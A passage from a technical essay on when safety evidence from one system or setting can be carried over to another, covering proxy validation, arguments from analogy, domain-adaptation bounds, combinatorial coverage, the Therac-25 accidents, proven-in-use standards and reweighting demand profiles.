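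Other researchers have worked on some of the missing parts. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman, Kuhn and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to measure differences between data sets. *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains* (Courchesne, Censi and Paull, 2021) measures how well a proxy predicts real-world results. The researchers ran ten programs for steering a small robot along a lane, both in a simulator and on the real robot, and compared the programs in pairs. One program counted as better than another if it drove at least as far and lasted at least as long. A proxy gets a perfect score of zero if it puts every pair in the same order as the real robot does. When the researchers made the simulated robot veer to one side, unlike the real one, the simulator's score got worse.

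Such a measurement requires runs on the target, which the developer may be unable to do. Ranking the systems correctly is also not enough for a safety case. Suppose three braking systems miss 1, 2 and 3 obstacles in 1,000 on a stand-in, but 10, 20 and 30 in 1,000 on the car. The stand-in ranks them correctly but understates their miss rates tenfold. Courchesne and colleagues also define a measure of the gap between scores on the stand-in and the target. They prefer to compare rankings because combining distance and time into a single gap requires somewhat subjective weights, but an assessor would need to know the gap.

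Their experiments also show that a proxy can help developers build a system even if it isn't good evidence about that system. A steering program trained in a simulator with the wrong camera angle scored 4 on the real robot, where a fully trained program scored about 55. But developers who started from that program needed 1,000 labelled examples from the real robot to reach the full score, compared with 9,000 if they started from scratch.

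Engineers can also get a closer match by making the proxy imitate the target. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) constructs programs that copy the behaviour of an AI controller and searches them for failures, so that the controller itself is run less often. This suits a search for failures, since engineers can try any suspicious case on the real controller. It gives weaker support for a claim that there are no failures, because the copy may be wrong in the rare cases where the controller fails.

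Researchers have not yet agreed on general conditions for reusing evidence. *Safe AI Evaluation* (November 2026) covers the controls that keep AI tests safe, but leaves to future research which findings about those controls other teams can reuse and what those teams must still test themselves.

### Six premises

Spelled out in full, an argument from a source system to a target system needs six premises:

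1. The evidence about the source system is sound.
2. It concerns the same hazard and the same claim as the target system's safety case.
3. The two systems share what produces the relevant behaviour.
4. The target system's setting is the same as the source system's, or no harsher.
5. The known differences between the systems do not raise the risk.
6. Direct evidence from the target system is enough to reveal unknown differences.

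Together they support the conclusion that the target system is no more likely than the source system to fail in the way that matters. They do not establish that the target system is safe enough.

Suppose a manufacturer's cars have encountered 30,000 pedestrians without a recorded miss by the emergency-braking system. By the earlier rule, this supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below one in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer now wants to rely on this record for a delivery van.

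**Sound evidence.** If the record is wrong, the error carries over even when the car and the van match perfectly. Suppose alert drivers brake first in nine out of ten cases where the system would have missed the pedestrian, and nobody records these cases. The same 30,000 encounters then support a pfd of only one in 1,000. In a review of 112 studies of AI safety cases, Lee and colleagues found that comparisons often left the baseline's own assurance undefined.

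Sound evidence must also be what it appears to be. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built nine faulty releases of an AI system to see which ones automatic checks would block. In one, somebody had changed a failed privacy test result to a pass, and in another, the team that built the model had signed off its own robustness test. A check that mainly looked for valid signatures stopped three releases. A fuller check, which also covered who had signed each result, when, and for which version and deployment, stopped eight. The ninth passed every check because of an unknown difference, the subject of the sixth premise.

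**The same hazard and claim.** If the cars' record showed that they seldom brake without reason, that would be sound evidence about unnecessary braking but little evidence about how often they fail to detect pedestrians. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) describes a similar gap when companies test general-purpose models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims about them.

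*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) addresses this premise explicitly. The template is for arguing that an AI model cannot help a person without technical expertise carry out a serious cyberattack. Evaluators test the model on hacking puzzles instead of real infrastructure, and the safety case must include a claim that the puzzles are a strong indicator of how much the model could help in a realistic attack. A separate claim covers the score threshold, because even with good puzzles, a dangerous model could score below a threshold that is set too high. The NIST process would be stronger if it included the same two claims for each misuse case.

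**Shared causes of behaviour.** The cars' success is evidence about the van only if the same causes produce the behaviour of both. If the van has the same camera and the same trained detector, engineers have reason to expect it to recognise the same pedestrians. A shared programming language gives them no such reason. Neither does a shared training algorithm, because detectors trained on different images can make different mistakes. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that very high confidence requires a thorough understanding of a system's inner workings as well as tests. With that understanding, an engineer can also tell which parts two systems must share. Theories of similarity differ over how to identify these parts when nobody fully understands the system.

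This premise also suggests a better stand-in than a vacuum. Engineers could put the car's camera and detector on a light, slow cart and drive it at people in padded suits. The cart's low weight and speed would make it fairly harmless, but its decisions would still come from the car's detector. The engineers would need a separate argument that the detector works on images taken at 70 km/h.

The argument must show that the new setting is no harsher for the system than the old one. For example, a pedestrian detector's record may come from cars driven mostly by day, while the new van makes its deliveries before dawn, when the same detector misses more pedestrians. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla accept an old result only if the recorded deployment matches the new one exactly. This rule is too strict for most vehicles, but a developer who relaxes it has to know which settings are harsher for the system.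 People's impressions are a poor guide, because a detector may perform poorly in a scene that any driver finds easy.

**Harmless known differences.** The van is heavier than the cars. At 70 km/h, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second stops in about 24 metres, while a van that slows by only 6 needs about 32. A detector that first recognises a pedestrian at 28 metres therefore leaves enough room for the car to stop but not the van, even though it performs identically in both. Developers need to consider such differences together as well as one by one, because a van with both slightly later detection and slightly weaker brakes may hit somebody even if either difference alone might be harmless.

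Lee and colleagues illustrate reasoning by analogy with an AI diagnostic tool that has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. The reasoning is that the new tool is also safe because only the interface has changed. They warn that such analogies need careful justification and weaken as the systems become less alike. Even in this example, the new interface could make a doctor overlook a warning that the old one displayed prominently, so the developer has to show that it doesn't.

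The argument also needs **enough direct evidence** from the target system itself, because the other premises cover only what the developer has thought of. No list of known differences would have included the hidden GPS dependence described in the first section.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often such hidden dependencies occur in machine-learning projects. They replayed 38,083 recorded changes to 714 public projects, whose developers use a tool that reruns a step only when one of its declared inputs has changed. Reusing old results avoided 83% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, the tool would have reused a result even though undeclared code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened at least once in 31% of the projects. They examined 40 of these cases by hand, confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, and judged that the change had plausibly altered the result in 14.

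One of the affected projects is the software that the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois, uses to value homes. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line in the script that calculates how evenly the valuations treat different properties. The project had not declared the script as an input, so the tool would have kept the old figures. The replay found outdated results after 83 of 264 changes. After the maintainers declared their scripts in August 2024, the replay found none after the next 141 changes.

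Developers can turn some unknown differences into known ones with fairly little effort. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically expanded each step's declared inputs to include all the code it imports, the share of changes with outdated results fell from 3.3% to 0.4%. They also considered rerunning a random fraction ρ of the reused checks. If a hidden dependency matters in n releases and each rerun would expose it, the probability that it goes undetected is (1 − ρ)^n. With 10% of checks rerun, the chance that it goes undetected through 20 releases is 12%.

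A van has no complete list of inputs for a computer to compare, so its manufacturer must test it. Repeating all 30,000 encounters would defeat the purpose of using the cars' record, so suppose the manufacturer stages 3,000. If an unknown difference has raised the pfd from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the van has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the difference has only doubled the pfd, to one in 5,000, that chance is about 55%. A short test can therefore rule out a large unknown difference but not a small one, which the manufacturer has to rule out by understanding the two systems or collecting more evidence.

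Some of that evidence can come after delivery. *AI Assurance for the Public* (Laplante and Kuhn, 2022) calls for developers to "trust but verify continuously", which includes checking a system once it is in use. This usefully extends the white paper's process, which ends with tests on the proxy, but it cannot replace the test before delivery. Without that test, pedestrians would be the first to encounter an undiscovered difference.

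## Which similarities justify carrying evidence over

The third premise requires the source system and the target system to share what produces the relevant behaviour. A developer can nearly always list many similarities between two systems, but many of them are irrelevant to whether the systems fail in the same way.

The manufacturer in the earlier example wants to rely on its cars' braking record for a delivery van. The vehicles have surface similarities, since both run on roads and carry a camera behind the windscreen. Much of the NIST taxonomy records similarities of this kind, but engineers can learn almost nothing about reliability from them. The two braking systems also have the same function, which is to brake for pedestrians. Knowing this helps engineers list the van's hazards, but two systems can detect pedestrians by different means and miss different people.

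A shared design process is somewhat better evidence. If the same team built both systems with the same reviews, its earlier success gives some reason to expect another. But by the earlier calculation, the chance of an eleventh success after ten is only 11 in 12. A team can also repeat its omissions. If it never photographs people in wheelchairs, both its detectors will probably have trouble with them.

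A developer can carry over a failure rate only if the earlier and new systems share the causes behind it, such as the same camera and the same trained detector. These causes include whatever prevented harm, which developers easily overlook, as well as whatever threatened it.

### What makes an analogy a good argument

Philosophers call this kind of inference the argument from analogy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reviews their theories. Counting similarities doesn't work as a way to judge such arguments, though John Stuart Mill's view encourages it. He thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion a little more probable. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical structure as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of one colour gather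 in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two systems from the causal relations within each. In 1966 she set three requirements: the systems must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally connected to the property in question, and no known difference may affect the essential properties or causes. The van's camera and detector meet the causal requirement because, unlike its paint, they are how the van recognizes pedestrians.

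The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning as it did electricity. His argument was good even though he knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. But his conclusion was "Let the experiment be made." An analogy can make an idea worth testing without making it probable enough to act on, and a safety case often relies on an analogy because nobody can run the full experiment.

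Paul Bartha's more recent theory has two conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected, in the source, to the property that the argument carries over, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the claim. The van's extra weight matters to the claim that it stops in time, but not to the claim that it recognises pedestrians.

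A closer match can weaken an argument when the shared feature makes the outcome less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, and so more like Antarctica, but life was more likely on the warmer planet because cold hinders it. Similarly, if a van has new brakes, a good record from cars with worn brakes would be better evidence about it than the same record from cars with new brakes.

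### The extrapolator's circle

A developer who has barely examined a new system will know of no critical differences between it and earlier systems. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries*. According to Sean Trott's review *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel rejects the rule that a result carries over unless somebody has a reason to think otherwise, a rule that would make extrapolation easiest where people know least.

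The developer therefore needs positive evidence that the same causes operate in the target. To show that the source is a suitable stand-in, the developer seems to need detailed knowledge of how the target behaves, but anyone with that knowledge doesn't need a stand-in. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi (2019) gives a simplified version in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. Suppose X causes Y through Z in the source. To confirm that the target works the same way, a researcher has to learn that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. The researcher then already knows that X causes Y in the target, so the evidence from the source adds nothing.

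Steel replies that the researcher need not compare the whole mechanism, only the stages where a significant difference is likely. Steel's example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Because it would be unethical to dose people to find out which animal they resemble, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Further along, the poison produced the same characteristic mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. The rat was therefore the better model, although nobody had traced the full chain of events in a human body.

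Researchers can compare the old and new systems at a late stage that every effect must pass through. If a difference at an earlier stage matters, it will show up there, so researchers who find no difference can leave the earlier stages unexamined.

Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method helps with predictions. In Steel's aflatoxin example, people had already eaten the poison and developed liver cancer, and the question was whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. A government planning a new programme has no such observations. Free bed nets may reduce malaria in one region, while people in another use them for fishing, and the government can't learn this from statistics collected before the nets arrive. Steel's method also establishes only that a cause operates in the target. A safety case needs the system's failure rate, or at least an upper limit on it.

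The van's manufacturer is also making a prediction, but it can test the parts of its system separately, which a government cannot do with a population. Images pass from the camera to the detector, the detector's output triggers a brake command, and the brakes slow the van. If the detector is unchanged, differences are most likely at the camera, which sits higher, and the brakes, which have more weight to stop. Engineers can test both without anyone stepping in front of the van. They can mount the camera at the new height, record pedestrians on an ordinary street, run the recordings through the detector, and measure the braking distance on an empty track. Khosrowi similarly suggests testing the insecticide used in bed nets on local mosquitoes before handing the nets out.

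The method is harder to apply if the van has a newly trained detector. Steel's researchers knew the stages of metabolism and had good reason to suspect particular ones. Engineers seldom have a comparable list of stages for the inside of a neural network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, finds no clear principles for deciding when a discovery about one language model's internal workings applies to another. Trott studied a simple component that directs a model's attention to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The study covered four sizes of model, with nine training runs of each that differed only in their random starting point. The component emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but its position in the network varied considerably.

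These networks were about as similar as separately trained networks can be. Even within one network, engineers may not know whether a mechanism they have found handles every version of a task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested a well-studied mechanism in the language model GPT-2 small on prompts that broke the assumptions it was thought to rely on. They concluded that such mechanisms may be more flexible than researchers had thought. That is encouraging for people who want to understand networks, but a safety case would also need evidence of how often the mechanism fails.

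For now, Steel's reply works much better for the equipment around a network than for the network itself. Engineers can compare the outputs of the old and new detectors, because everything the cameras reveal about a pedestrian passes through those outputs. But this amounts to testing the target. It is safer and cheaper than testing the whole van, but a feasible number of recordings can support only a modest claim, and any stronger claim still depends on the old system's record.

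### A bound on how much worse a model can do

Some researchers have tried to replace judgements of similarity with a number. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a model h that sorts inputs into two classes, such as images with and without a pedestrian. Developers know its error rate on source data, ε_S(h), and want to limit its error rate on target data, ε_T(h). Leaving aside sampling error, the limit is

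ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + λ.

D measures how different the source and target inputs are. Two models of the kind under consideration may disagree more often on one dataset than on the other, and D is the largest gap between those two disagreement rates for any pair of models. (The original formula writes D as half of a distance.) The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model of this kind can achieve.

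The proof uses h*, the model that achieves λ. On the target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on the target data than on the source data, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus D, plus the source and target errors of h*, which add up to λ.

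Suppose the detector errs on 2% of the cars' images, D is 5 percentage points, and the best joint model errs on 1% of the cars' images and 2% of the van's. The detector's error rate on the van's images is then at most 2 + 5 + (1 + 2) = 10%. The true rate may be much lower, but a guarantee of 10% is useless to somebody who needs at most one failure in 10,000.

Engineers can estimate D without knowing which images contain pedestrians, because they only compare models with one another. But they need a great many images. Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error that depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models of a given kind can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of only 10 and a million images from each vehicle, this term would add about 7 percentage points to the limit at 95% confidence. Reducing the term to one in 10,000 would take about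 900 billion images from each vehicle, and large neural networks would need even more because their VC dimension is far higher.

λ is a more basic obstacle. It includes the best joint model's errors on the van's images, and nobody can count those without knowing which of the images contain pedestrians. A developer might hope to assume that λ is small because the images look alike and a pedestrian is a pedestrian in either vehicle. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that this assumption can fail completely.

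One of their examples can be retold with twelve images arranged from dark to bright, taken alternately from the van and the cars. All six van images contain a pedestrian, and none of the car images do. Each available model reports a pedestrian in every image darker than some threshold. A model that never reports a pedestrian is right on every car image and wrong on every van image. Yet the two sets look similar, with D only 1/6, while λ is 5/6. With 1,000 images from the van and 1,000 from the cars, D falls to 1/1,000 and λ rises to 999/1,000. The two sets therefore look more alike as the engineers collect more data, but the model is still wrong on every van image.

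Real detectors are less crude than this, but Ben-David and colleagues prove that similar inputs and an unchanged rule connecting inputs to labels are not enough for any learning method to guarantee success without labelled target data. This is the extrapolator's circle again. To measure λ, the manufacturer needs labelled images from the van, and with those it could measure the detector's errors directly.

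The bound also covers only one model on two sets of data. If the van has a different detector, engineers must add the rate at which the old and new detectors disagree on the van's images, which they can measure without labels. Proxy validation is harder because, as Laplante and colleagues observe, both the model and its environment may change. If a robot vacuum senses furniture through its bumper, engineers can't run it on the car's camera images to check whether the two systems agree.

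Practical shortcuts sometimes work better than theory guarantees. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that the change in a model's average confidence on new data predicted its loss of accuracy well across a wide range of data sets, though it describes the problem as far from solved. A drop in confidence is a useful warning, but a detector that is confidently wrong will not show one.

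### Combinations of conditions

Combinatorial coverage difference shows engineers what is missing from the old record, which a single distance can't do. It lists combinations of conditions that occur in one data set but not in another. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) explain the method in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*. It grew out of software testing, where studies of ordinary software had found that a single input value or a combination of two causes most failures.

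Suppose the cars' record contains three kinds of scene: a dry day in town, a wet day in the country and a dry night in the country. The van will meet a wet day in town, a dry night in town and a wet night in town. The cars have driven by day and night, in dry and wet weather, and in town and country, so a checklist of single conditions shows no gap. A checklist of pairs shows three gaps, because the cars have not driven in town in wet weather, in town at night, or at night in wet weather.

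| Conditions | Pairs in the cars' record | Pairs the van will meet | Missing from the cars' record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | day–dry, day–wet, night–dry | day–wet, night–dry, night–wet | night–wet |
| Light and place | day–town, day–country, night–country | day–town, night–town | night–town |
| Weather and place | dry–town, dry–country, wet–country | dry–town, wet–town | wet–town |

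Three of the seven pairs the van will meet are missing from the cars' record, so the coverage difference is 3/7, or 43%. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the same fraction formally. It is 0 when the old data contain every combination in the new data and 1 when they contain none. The fraction leaves out the five of the cars' nine pairs that are missing from the van's list, which are harmless because the van will never meet them. Kuhn and colleagues also describe a similarity ratio, which divides the number of shared pairs by the number of pairs in either set. Here that ratio is 4/12 whichever vehicle comes first, so it can't distinguish harmless gaps from dangerous ones.

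An experiment on satellite images, described by Kuhn in *Assured Autonomy* and taken from a 2021 paper by Lanus and colleagues, shows why the direction of transfer matters. Models had to decide whether an image contained an aircraft. A model trained on 21,151 images from Southern California did worse when applied to Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 images from Northern California had no such drop in the south. The researchers described each image by twelve features, with three ranges of values for each. The smaller data set was the better preparation because it left fewer gaps. Only 2% of the pairs of values in the southern images were missing from the northern ones, while 12% of the pairs in the northern images were missing from the southern ones.

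This evidence comes from one pair of data sets, and the researchers found the explanation after seeing the results. More recent work supports the general idea but suggests that the coverage difference is too simple a measure. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* reports that in its 2026 experiments accuracy fell as the mix of pairs in the test data moved away from the mix in training, even after allowing for the smaller variety of examples. The coverage difference does not reflect this mix, because it counts a pair as covered if it occurs once. One occurrence can be enough to expose a fault in ordinary software, but a learned model may need many examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often each combination occurred in the training data. In their pilot study, an uneven mix sometimes hurt performance and sometimes improved it, and adding data did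 not always help.

Coverage difference is most useful as a list of tests to run. The manufacturer in the example should try its van in town on wet nights before relying on the cars' record. A low score is weaker evidence, because engineers choose which conditions to record, and a condition nobody thought of can't appear as a gap. The measure also compares only the situations that systems face, and two systems can face identical demands but differ in what keeps people safe.

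### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), differed from its predecessor in this way. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, so a patient would receive a huge dose if the strong beam came on without the target in place. The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that did not depend on the computer. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of it reused from its earlier machines.

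At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time, which left the machine set partly for X-rays and partly for electrons. Two patients there died from overdoses caused by this fault.

A physicist at the University of Chicago then found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been typing unusual sequences and blowing the machine's fuses. Its protective circuits had kept the beam off, so no patient was hurt and the faulty software appeared sound.

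Such a record can be badly misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that the software sets the machine up dangerously once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks fail to catch this once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, the older machine gives an overdose once in ten million treatments. It would probably give none in 100,000 treatments, and by the earlier rule that record would support a rate below one in 33,000 at 95% confidence. Without the interlocks, the same software would give about ten overdoses in the next 100,000 treatments.

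The two machines would have passed most checks of similarity. They had the same maker, the same purpose and some of the same code, which is a closer match than most developers can offer. They even shared a cause of failure. But Bartha's first condition requires identifying what connected the shared features to the good record, and that was largely the interlocks. Their removal was a critical difference. AECL had made the change itself, so the extrapolator's circle did not prevent it from knowing about that difference.

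A proper check would have worked backwards from the harm, listing everything on the Therac-20 that could stop a software error from injuring a patient, and then looked for each item on the Therac-25. For each missing safeguard, AECL would have needed to know how often it had been triggered on the Therac-20, counting blown fuses and refused treatments as software failures even though nobody was hurt. The check should also have compared how operators used the machines, including how fast they typed. A coverage table could have exposed the untested combination of a changed treatment and a quick correction, but only if somebody had recorded the timing.

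AECL's 1983 safety analysis did none of this for the software. It assumed that simulator testing and field use had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of its calculations.

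## The same system in a new setting

AECL reused part of its software in an altered machine. Developers also move systems to new settings without altering them. For example, a manufacturer may start selling a braking system in a country with darker winters, or a hospital may install diagnostic software that another hospital already uses. Developers then don't need to compare two designs, because the system that produced the earlier record is the one being deployed. The argument depends on whether the new setting is the same as the old one, or at least no harsher.

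### Proven in use

A proven-in-use argument relies on a system's past operation to show that it is fit for a further use. Developers mostly need it for components that were not built to a safety standard. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, normally requires developers to follow its rules throughout development. *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, from Analog Devices, explains that the standard also offers a second route for components that were developed differently but have a great deal of operating experience.

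That route is narrow. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum a user must have, including logged hours of use, records of firmware versions, a formal system for recording failures that separates dangerous ones from safe ones, and evidence that the application is "clearly comparable". IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a specification for reusing existing software, provides for proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2.

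Accounts of IEC 61508 differ on how closely the new use must match the old. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes the standard as requiring an identical system under identical conditions of use. A 2005 IEC explanation, which Omron reproduces in *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, also accepts conditions "sufficiently close to" the old ones, provided that the developer analyses and tests any difference.

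The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has its own version, which BSI's *Road vehicles functional safety supporting processes* lists alongside change management and verification. The worked example in the ISO (2012) guidance defines the component, analyses what has changed, and then sets target values. For the most critical functions, the target is fewer than one incident in a billion hours, but with only 70% confidence. Meeting it takes about 1.2 billion failure-free hours, compared with 3 billion for 95% confidence. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate 1.2 billion hours in three years, which few other industries could match.

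In aviation the same kind of evidence is called product service history. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), shows that only a small part of a long history may be relevant. For example, of 10,000 copies of a program in use, perhaps only ten do a job like the proposed one. If a function runs only during landing, the developer should count landings, not flight hours.

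Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) studied the current rules in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*. Under these rules, an applicant must show, among other things, that the old use exercised the software in all its operational modes and with the relevant combinations of inputs, and that any code switched off in the old use will stay off in the new one. Mutuel and colleagues turned such criteria into decision diagrams and found that most paths ended in discarding the service history.

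They also report a European threshold for bought-in electronic hardware in the most critical aircraft functions. Hardware can meet it with at least two years of use and more than a million hours in aircraft and other safety applications. Even with no failures in a million hours, the earlier rule would support a claim of only one failure in about 330,000 hours, at 95% confidence. The requirement for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, so service experience of this length can only supplement other evidence.

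Software that the FAA has already approved is much easier to move to another aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows the original approval to stand if the software is unmodified, was developed to a high enough level of rigour, and has an acceptable usage history. This is partly reasonable, because moving a program doesn't change how it was developed. But the development work mainly shows that the program meets its requirements, and those requirements may be wrong for the new aircraft.

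### How strict the rule should be

Salako and colleagues call the demand for identical conditions "too Draconian". They accept that after any change, however small, the old runs are no longer a sample of the system's future runs. But they argue that a small change makes the old runs only a little less relevant, because such changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Discarding the old runs does the most harm where developers need very high reliability and never have enough evidence.

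The argument for strictness is that even a small difference in inputs can make the old record badly misleading. Some programs have a maintenance mode in which they stop doing their critical job, and a particular combination of inputs switches it on. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a customer whose inputs match the old record exactly, except that this combination occasionally occurs. The program fails repeatedly in its new use, even though the two sets of inputs are almost identical.

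Ladkin (2013) gives an invented example in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*. A hundred temperature sensors have run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which by the earlier rule is enough for SIL 1 at 99% confidence. They normally work at about 100°C. The temperature can reach 500°C when something goes wrong, but the operators then shut the plant down, and the sensor's software restarts with it. A new customer's plant reaches such temperatures for a few hours every day, which is still within the sensor's specification. The sensor also has new supporting chips that tolerate heat less well. It now repeatedly reports several errors at once until its error log runs out of memory. It fails about once every two weeks, some 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows. An assessor had judged the two uses "sufficiently similar", the test that Ladkin found in the 2010 edition of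 IEC 61508.

Read literally, though, the strict rule would exclude nearly all evidence. For an operating system, Ladkin and Littlewood count everything between start-up and shutdown as one run, so hardly any run will repeat another's inputs exactly. They also admit they cannot see how anyone would show that the future mix of inputs will be identical to the past one.

The maintenance-mode example shows that a small change can be disastrous, but it doesn't show that small changes usually are. Salako and colleagues give no figure for how rare such disasters are. They propose stating a probability that the new use is no worse than the old one and calculating from that. The same method applies to a new system. Before relying on a judgement of that probability, a developer can often work out part of the new setting's effect directly.

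### Reweighting the old record

The day-and-night calculation in the first section works for any set of demand types. If type i makes up a share t_i of all demands, and the system fails on a fraction q_i of them, then

pfd = t_1 q_1 + t_2 q_2 + … + t_n q_n.

A new setting changes the shares. In this example, hard demands rise from 1% to 10% of the total:

| Type of demand | Failure rate | Old share | New share | Contribution to old pfd | Contribution to new pfd |
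|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.0000099 | 0.000009 |
| Hard | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | about 0.00002 | about 0.00011 |

The system fails more than five times as often, although nothing in it has changed.

Developers seldom know the failure rate for each type, especially when they have seen no failures. They can still limit the damage. Each type's contribution to the pfd grows by the same factor as its share, so the total can't grow by more than the largest of these factors:

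new pfd ≤ (largest ratio of new share to old share) × old pfd.

Here the largest ratio is 10. A record of 30,000 failure-free demands, which supports a pfd below one in 10,000 in the old setting, therefore supports a pfd below one in 1,000 in the new setting at the same confidence. This claim is much weaker, but making it is better than discarding the record. However, if the new setting includes a type of demand that never occurred in the old one, the ratio is infinite and the record sets no limit on the pfd in the new setting.

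The calculation assumes that the failure rate within each type stays fixed, but it may change because each type is a mixture. "Pedestrian at night" covers lit streets and unlit lanes, so the rate for this type will probably rise in a district with more unlit lanes. Engineers can split the type in two, but then they have fewer old demands of each kind.

How long a system runs without a restart is also part of its setting. Daniels and Tudor point out that a million copies of a program running for an hour each give no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile. The battery's designers had expected it to run for hours at a time, according to Ferrell and Ferrell, but its operators had kept it on for days, and a small error in its clock had built up.

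### When a result can move between populations

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal inference, have worked out general conditions for applying a result from one population to another, which they call transportability. In one of their examples, researchers have run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If age is the only difference that matters, they can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by New York's ages:

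P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The expression do(x) means that the researchers assign treatment x rather than observe who takes it. The calculation is the same as the one for pfd, with age groups in place of types of demand.

The formula holds if, among people of the same age who receive the same treatment, the city makes no difference to the outcome. For a braking system, the matching condition is that the chance of a miss for a given type of demand is the same in both settings. To check this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. The formula is valid only if the variables used for the weighting block every route from those marks to the outcome.

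The diagram matters because weighting by the wrong variable can make an estimate worse. Consider the braking system from the first section, which misses one pedestrian in 100 at night and has a pfd of about 0.0011 when 10% of demands come at night. Suppose the cars' logs don't record darkness but do record whether the dashboard lights were on, which happened only at night. The vans also meet 10% of their pedestrians at night, but their dashboard lights are always on. Weighting by dashboard lights would treat every van journey as a night journey and give a pfd of 0.01, about nine times too high. If van drivers left the lights off at night, the same method would give a dangerously low figure. The logs would not reveal either mistake, so an engineer has to know that darkness affects the detector and dashboard lights do not.

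### Harsh tests and milder use

Engineers sometimes test a system under deliberately severe conditions and claim that it will do at least as well in ordinary use, since evidence from a harsher setting should still hold in a milder one. Salako and colleagues set two conditions for such a claim. Within each type of demand, the test must draw demands in the same way as real use does, so that the system's failure rate for that type stays the same. The types that are more common in the test than in real use must also be the ones on which the system fails more often.

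Suppose half the test demands are hard, compared with 10% in use. With the failure rates in the table, the pfd is about 0.0005 in the test and 0.00011 in use, so any upper limit that the test establishes also holds in use. If the engineers are wrong about which type is harder, the pfd in use can be at most 1.8 times the pfd in the test, because the supposedly easy type makes up 50% of the test and 90% of use. Leaving a type out of the test is a much worse mistake, because the test then sets no limit on how often the system fails on that type.

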